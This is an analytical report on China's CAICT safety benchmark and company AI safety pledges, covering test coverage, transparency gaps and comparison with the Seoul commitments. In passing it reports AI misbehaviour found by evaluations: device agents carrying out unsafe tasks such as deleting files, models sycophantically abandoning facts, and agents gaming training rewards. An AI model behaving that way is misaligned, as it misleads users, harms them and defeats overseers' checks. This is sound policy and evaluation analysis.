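The frontier dimension includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to Concordia AI's spring 2026 issue of *AI Safety in China*. This is a large change from two ambiguous items on "AI consciousness". But the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the framework, and Concordia AI could not tell when results on the frontier risks would follow.

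CAICT and AIIA held workshops on agent safety in late 2024, including one on cyberattacks by agents, and announced plans for assessment norms. The subject became urgent in early 2026, when an open-source agent, OpenClaw, spread quickly across China and several government bodies issued warnings about it. CAICT researchers and two universities disclosed a vulnerability and published a patch, while AIIA began security tests focused on cloud providers.

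The benchmark's results for the first quarter of 2026 covered agents that run on a user's own device. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse to carry out unsafe or malicious tasks. This is probably the most important result in the series so far, because it suggests that an agent could behave well in conversation, and do well on the 2024 questions, but still carry out a harmful request such as deleting someone's files.

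The round for the third quarter, published on 5 November 2026, tested 26 models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. CAICT checked whether the models would stick to the facts and to their own judgement. On average they gave in 9.4% of the time, and the worst did so 25.5% of the time, according to TMTPost's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026). Eleven models were below 5% and 14 were above 10%, leaving at most one in between. The 11 low rates suggest that developers can reduce sycophancy.

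For the sycophancy round, CAICT also drew on a 2026 framework for AI safety evaluation in "the industrial and information technology sectors". The framework probably comes from MIIT or its standards committee, because that phrase is the usual description of the ministry's remit and appears in the title of the committee's 2025 guide. If so, the benchmark is moving closer to official standards.

### Why CAICT tests what it does

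CAICT's main argument for a shared benchmark is that many tests measure what models can do but few measure whether they are safe, a point it takes from Stanford University's *AI Index Report*. It adds that companies vary in their ability to test their own models, and that fields such as finance and medicine lack suitable tests.

CAICT is also open about its focus on compliance. In the survey of global safety testing in its January 2026 report, it places AIIA's benchmark under content safety and says that the tests help to hold legal "bottom lines and red lines". Under a separate heading, it describes how the American evaluator METR and the Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, test whether models have reached dangerous levels of capability. CAICT wrote in its November 2025 report that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions,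 while Chinese ones focus more on whether models comply with China's laws, policies and values.

The November report also prioritizes harms by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Harms that are serious and already happening come first. Loss of control over very advanced AI gets a "medium-low" priority, because CAICT considers it extremely severe but unlikely in the near term. CAICT still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation for it.

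This is a reasonable way to divide a safety budget but a weaker argument for leaving a risk untested, because tests are one of the main ways to check the estimate of likelihood, and they cost little compared with the harm in question. It is harder to explain why the report does not mention chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. CAICT had discussed such misuse in its own publications in 2024, and its president, Yu Xiaohui, had spoken publicly about the issue's importance.

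### What outsiders can check

CAICT usually names the models or companies that took part in a test round but doesn't publish each model's results. Researchers therefore can't track a model across rounds or tell how widely a dangerous model is used. Readers can sometimes infer partial results. In the code tests, nine of the 15 models came from Alibaba and only four of the 15 were rated below medium risk, so at least five of Alibaba's models must have been rated medium or high risk.

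The practical case for anonymity is that companies might stop volunteering if a bad result could embarrass them, and CAICT would then learn less about their models. Other testers also withhold names. MLCommons, an industry consortium that has developed a Chinese-language safety test, gives anonymous scores in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* on the grounds that the test is still under development. That excuse is less convincing for CAICT after more than two years of results. CAICT also doesn't need volunteers to test open-source models, which anyone can download, so it could at least name those.

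Keeping the questions private is easier to defend, because if CAICT released them all, developers could train their models on the answers and raise their scores without making the models safer. But outsiders then can't judge whether the questions are fair, how many concern politics, or whether a change in the average score comes from better models or easier questions. Publishing a sample from each category, along with the rules for marking answers, would let them check much of this with little downside.

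CAICT staff have worked more openly on other projects. *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether models give accurate short answers on safety topics. Most of the team worked at Alibaba, and two members worked at CAICT. They published the paper at a major conference on computational linguistics, where other researchers could examine the method.

CAICT may come under pressure from abroad to be more open about its tests. In March 2026 Wei Kai became a vice-chair of a new AI safety working group at TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. At the group's first meeting, its chair, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise one another's test results. Foreign testers would find it hard to recognise a CAICT score without knowing which model it belongs to and how CAICT marked the answers.

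## The company safety commitments since December 2024

CAICT tests finished models, and since December 2024 it has also asked companies to make public promises about how they develop and manage them. Seventeen companies signed the first version of the Safety Commitments, and 18 later described what they had done to keep their promises. CAICT has talked about verifying those descriptions, but it is unclear whether it has started.

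### Where the pledge came from

In 2024 CAICT worked with Concordia AI to collect practices for managing frontier risks. The Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺) that followed in December are much broader and mostly concern ordinary security. Concordia AI has since reported on them in detail and fairly favourably, though its work with CAICT is a possible source of bias.

CAICT's January 2026 safety report says that CAICT researched and drafted the commitments and issued them through AIIA. The alliance contributed its name and its access to companies. Neither the pledge nor CAICT's account of it credits the institute. The institute's staff probably took part, given Hu Naying's posts in both organisations, but that month the institute put its name only on a separate report about managing AI risk.

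The first companies signed on 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). CAICT then asked them to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including how they had organised their safety teams and what datasets they used for safety tests. It encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk and pointed to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Both cover dangerous capabilities, so CAICT was asking for information on frontier risk that the pledge barely covers.

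### The six commitments

The table summarises what companies promise in AIIA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024).

| Commitment | What a company promises to do |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Name a person responsible for AI safety and security and set up a specialist team; set "safety risk baselines"; take appropriate precautions with open-source releases; manage risks throughout development and deployment |
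| Model safety | Have specialists attack its models in tests (red-teaming) before each release or update; test large models' understanding, reasoning and decisions, and their performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law |
| Data security | Detect and deal with data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in training data; encrypt operational data and control access to it; stop models from leaking private or commercial information |
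| Infrastructure security | Monitor and protect hardware and software; run regular mock attacks on its own systems; prepare an emergency procedure that assigns responsibilities and includes improvements afterwards |
| Transparency | Disclose its safety measures and its models' abilities, suitable uses and limits; tell the public about risks, for example in model documentation or service agreements |
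| Frontier safety research | Study the risks of new applications such as agents and robots, including bias and "uncontrollable elements"; share the findings; develop AI that helps with social problems |

The promises on data and infrastructure are the most concrete. An auditor with access to a company could check whether it encrypts user data or has an emergency procedure. But a well-run technology company would do most of this anyway, so the pledge may have changed little in these areas.

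The first two commitments leave the important decisions to the company. Each company sets its own baselines, which in the Chinese wording need only suit "actual needs" (符合实际需求). It also promises to test a model before release, but not to hold back a model that does badly. If the tests showed that a model could write working malware, the company could still release it without breaking its promise to test.

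The transparency commitment is also easy to meet at a minimum level, because a paragraph in a service agreement counts as informing the public. The sixth commitment comes closest to addressing loss of control of AI. It mentions "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, but the pledge doesn't define them and companies only have to study them.

Companies accept "the oversight of all stakeholders" in the pledge's preamble, but the pledge names no body to carry out that oversight and sets no penalty for breaking a commitment.

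### Comparison with the Seoul commitments

Seven months earlier, the British and South Korean governments had announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one because the two are so similar, with identical wording in places. In both, companies promise red-teaming, openness about what their models can and can't do, an internal structure for safety, and research on risks. They also promise to use advanced AI on major social problems.

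The Seoul and Chinese commitments differ mainly in what happens when a test goes badly. The Seoul commitments centre on thresholds, or red lines. A company should decide in advance which risks would be unacceptable and what it will do if a model reaches them. If a new model gave an amateur real help in making a dangerous virus, for example, the company should already have a policy for that result. Under the Chinese commitments, a company should have a safety team and a process for dealing with risks, but it need not have decided what would stop a release.

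Singer's explanation is that red lines could have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show support for AI and was worried about the lasting effects of its earlier crackdown on technology companies. The range of companies may also have mattered, because the pledge had to suit telecoms operators and security firms as well as the developers of the most capable models, and data protection is relevant to all of them.

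The Chinese pledge is stronger in some respects. It contains more detailed promises on data and infrastructure, and a specific one on open-source releases, where Chinese developers are especially competitive. Any safety pledge should cover such releases, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. But the promise is to take "appropriate" precautions, which could mean almost anything, including a warning in the documentation.

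The organisers of the Seoul commitments approached several Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed there. Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories by early 2025. CAICT's pledge therefore brought in many companies that had made no comparable promise, though its terms were less demanding.

### Who has signed

The first 17 signatories included the large technology companies Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and the model developers DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. ByteDance joined through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. An AI subsidiary of China Telecom also signed, as did China Mobile and established AI companies such as iFlytek and SenseTime. In one English copy of the list, DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", a literal translation of its Chinese name, so a search for "DeepSeek" can miss it. The most obvious absence is Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models.

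By July 2025 the commitments had 22 signatories. The five newcomers were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). None is mainly a developer of frontier models, so the increase is better evidence of the pledge's appeal across industry than of its coverage of the most dangerous systems. CAICT still gave the figure as 22 in January 2026, and it is unclear whether any company has joined since.

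### What companies disclosed

In July 2025, CAICT and AIIA opened a website on which 18 companies disclosed 43 practices for carrying out the six commitments. These included practices on safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. If each practice came from a single company, the companies disclosed an average of about 2.4 each, fewer than one per commitment. Concordia AI found the summaries "relatively generic" and lacking detailed information about individual companies' practices.

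CAICT's January report describes some signatories' practices in more detail, although it does not link these examples to the 43 disclosures:

- China Mobile issued internal guidelines on AI safety risks, covering its infrastructure and the AI services it provides and uses.
- Tencent's Zhuque Lab built AI Infra Guard, a tool that can check 30 kinds of AI software component for known weaknesses.
- iFlytek audited the code of its training platform, its model interfaces and its administration system, and ran mock attacks on them. It was looking for flaws such as ways to get in without authorisation.

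Tencent's tool is the easiest of these to check, because anyone with a copy can run it on software with known flaws and see what it finds. To judge whether China Mobile's guidelines matter, an outsider would need to see them and evidence that staff follow them. It would help to know how many serious flaws iFlytek's audit found and how quickly the company fixed them, but CAICT gives neither figure.

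The disclosures are therefore weak evidence that companies are keeping their promises. They would be much more useful if companies named the model they tested, described the test, gave the failure rate and explained what they changed before release. CAICT could also compare the companies' accounts with its own benchmark results.

Western companies have published more, but their record is also poor. The Frontier Model Forum lists 12 published company frameworks for managing frontier risk, none from a Chinese company. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against established risk-management practice and found a median of about 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the group would still score only 54%. Outsiders could assess these frameworks because the developers had published them. The Chinese disclosures don't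 contain enough information for a similar assessment.

### CnAISDA and the July 2025 framework

The July 2025 disclosures coincided with a new version of the pledge, which CAICT released through a different organisation, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its founders launched it in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris and described it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. They included Tsinghua University, Peking University, Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CAICT and another think tank under MIIT. CnAISDA's website lists Wei Kai among its leaders.

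*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces CnAISDA to a small group of Chinese scientists who began worrying about advanced AI in the late 2010s. Britain held the first AI safety summit in 2023, and both Britain and the United States founded safety institutes. After that, well-connected Chinese experts, including the former diplomat Fu Ying and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, wanted a body that could take part in the same discussions. Singer, Elmgren and Guest think the government backed them mainly because it wanted a role in global AI governance.

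That origin helps explain CnAISDA's limits. Its main purpose is to represent China abroad, and it also advises the government. The British and American institutes test advanced models themselves, but CnAISDA leaves testing to its members. The arrangement also spares the government from choosing one of several competing institutions as its official safety institute.

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, released the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* with representatives of three other institutions. CAICT's announcement includes the full text, which contains seven commitments. The first five are essentially the same as in 2024. The seventh is new and covers international exchanges on managing risk, public education and narrowing the gap between those who can use AI and those who can't.

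The sixth commitment changed most. It now includes preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations. Concordia AI notes that the framework doesn't define these risks and no longer mentions agents or robots. The revision strengthened the language on people misusing AI but removed the phrase "uncontrollable elements", which was the clearest reference to AI escaping human control.

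Other statements from the same circle were more specific. Yu warned at the conference that AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and CnAISDA's founding document called for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic risks. CAICT could have put either point into the framework, but it is harder to get companies to accept a threshold that might delay a product than to call for thresholds in general.

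It is also doubtful whether the framework binds any company. In the opening paragraph, "members" of CnAISDA launch it and promise to treat it as their code of conduct, but the founding members are universities, laboratories and think tanks. The published text lists no company signatures. In its announcement, CAICT says it will put the framework into practice with "signatory companies" (签署企业), and Concordia AI treats the 22 companies as signatories of an updated pledge. But in its January 2026 report, CAICT links the 22 signatures to the December 2024 commitments and mentions the framework separately. Most likely, the companies have signed the 2024 text and CAICT hopes they will follow the additions too.

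### The dispute over how serious this is

In January 2025, Singer was fairly optimistic about the pledge, partly because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities. By October he was more cautious. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), an article by Elmgren, Singer and Guest for AI Frontiers, made compliance a key test of Chinese concern about safety. It pointed out that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, although compliance elsewhere was patchy too. It also said that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the "second round" of Chinese commitments, and that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget.

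One critic replied that the supposed second round was only AIIA's plan for follow-up work, so DeepSeek had nothing to sign yet. The critic also said that DeepSeek, along with other large companies, had already disclosed how it was carrying out the original commitments.

The critic is probably right about DeepSeek. No list of the companies that signed the July framework has been published, so the absence of one company's name is weak evidence. Concordia AI also counted the five newcomers as joining the original 17, which included DeepSeek. Calling the framework a work plan is less convincing, because it has no schedule, assigns no tasks, and is presented as a set of promises. Companies' disclosures don't settle the matter either, since a company can describe a safety team without showing that the team has ever delayed a release.

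The doubts about compliance and resources are harder to answer. CnAISDA can do without a large staff if CAICT does the work, and CAICT did follow up on the pledge within months. Government backing also gives companies a reason to cooperate. But companies can satisfy a vague pledge with little effort, and it is hard to know whether the ministry would object if one protected its data well but neglected frontier risks. A signatory delaying or changing a model because of the commitments would be much better evidence of their influence than another company signing them.

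### Follow-up in 2026

When CAICT announced the framework, it promised to implement it through disclosures, testing and verification. Six months later, its January report still described checking whether disclosures were true and effective as future work. The report gave the example of a Singaporean pilot in which companies from several countries had their AI systems tested under a common framework, and the organisers published the shared problems and best practices. A Chinese version would be a large improvement on unverified summaries. It is unclear whether CAICT has begun one, published a second round of disclosures or challenged any company's account.

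Some signatories have taken relevant steps of their own. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter reported on a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model, and DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from gaming their training rewards. These steps fit the commitments on safety teams, careful release and research, but nothing connects them directly to the pledge. They could equally be responses to more capable models, customers or regulators.

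At the China Internet Conference in July 2026, 31 companies, including Tencent and Baidu, became the first to sign a narrower pledge on how AI agents handle personal information, according to Sina's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026). It is unclear whether CAICT was involved.

Whether companies make stricter commitments on frontier risk depends partly on what the government worries about. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese authorities were still focused mainly on information security and politically sensitive content. It predicted little progress on proposals about loss of control, and described cooperation against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks as more promising. The July 2025 framework fits that assessment, since it added language on abuse but not on loss of control. But in September 2026 Concordia AI reported that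 China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and biological risks. If that concern lasts, CAICT will be in a better position to ask companies for thresholds than it was in 2024.
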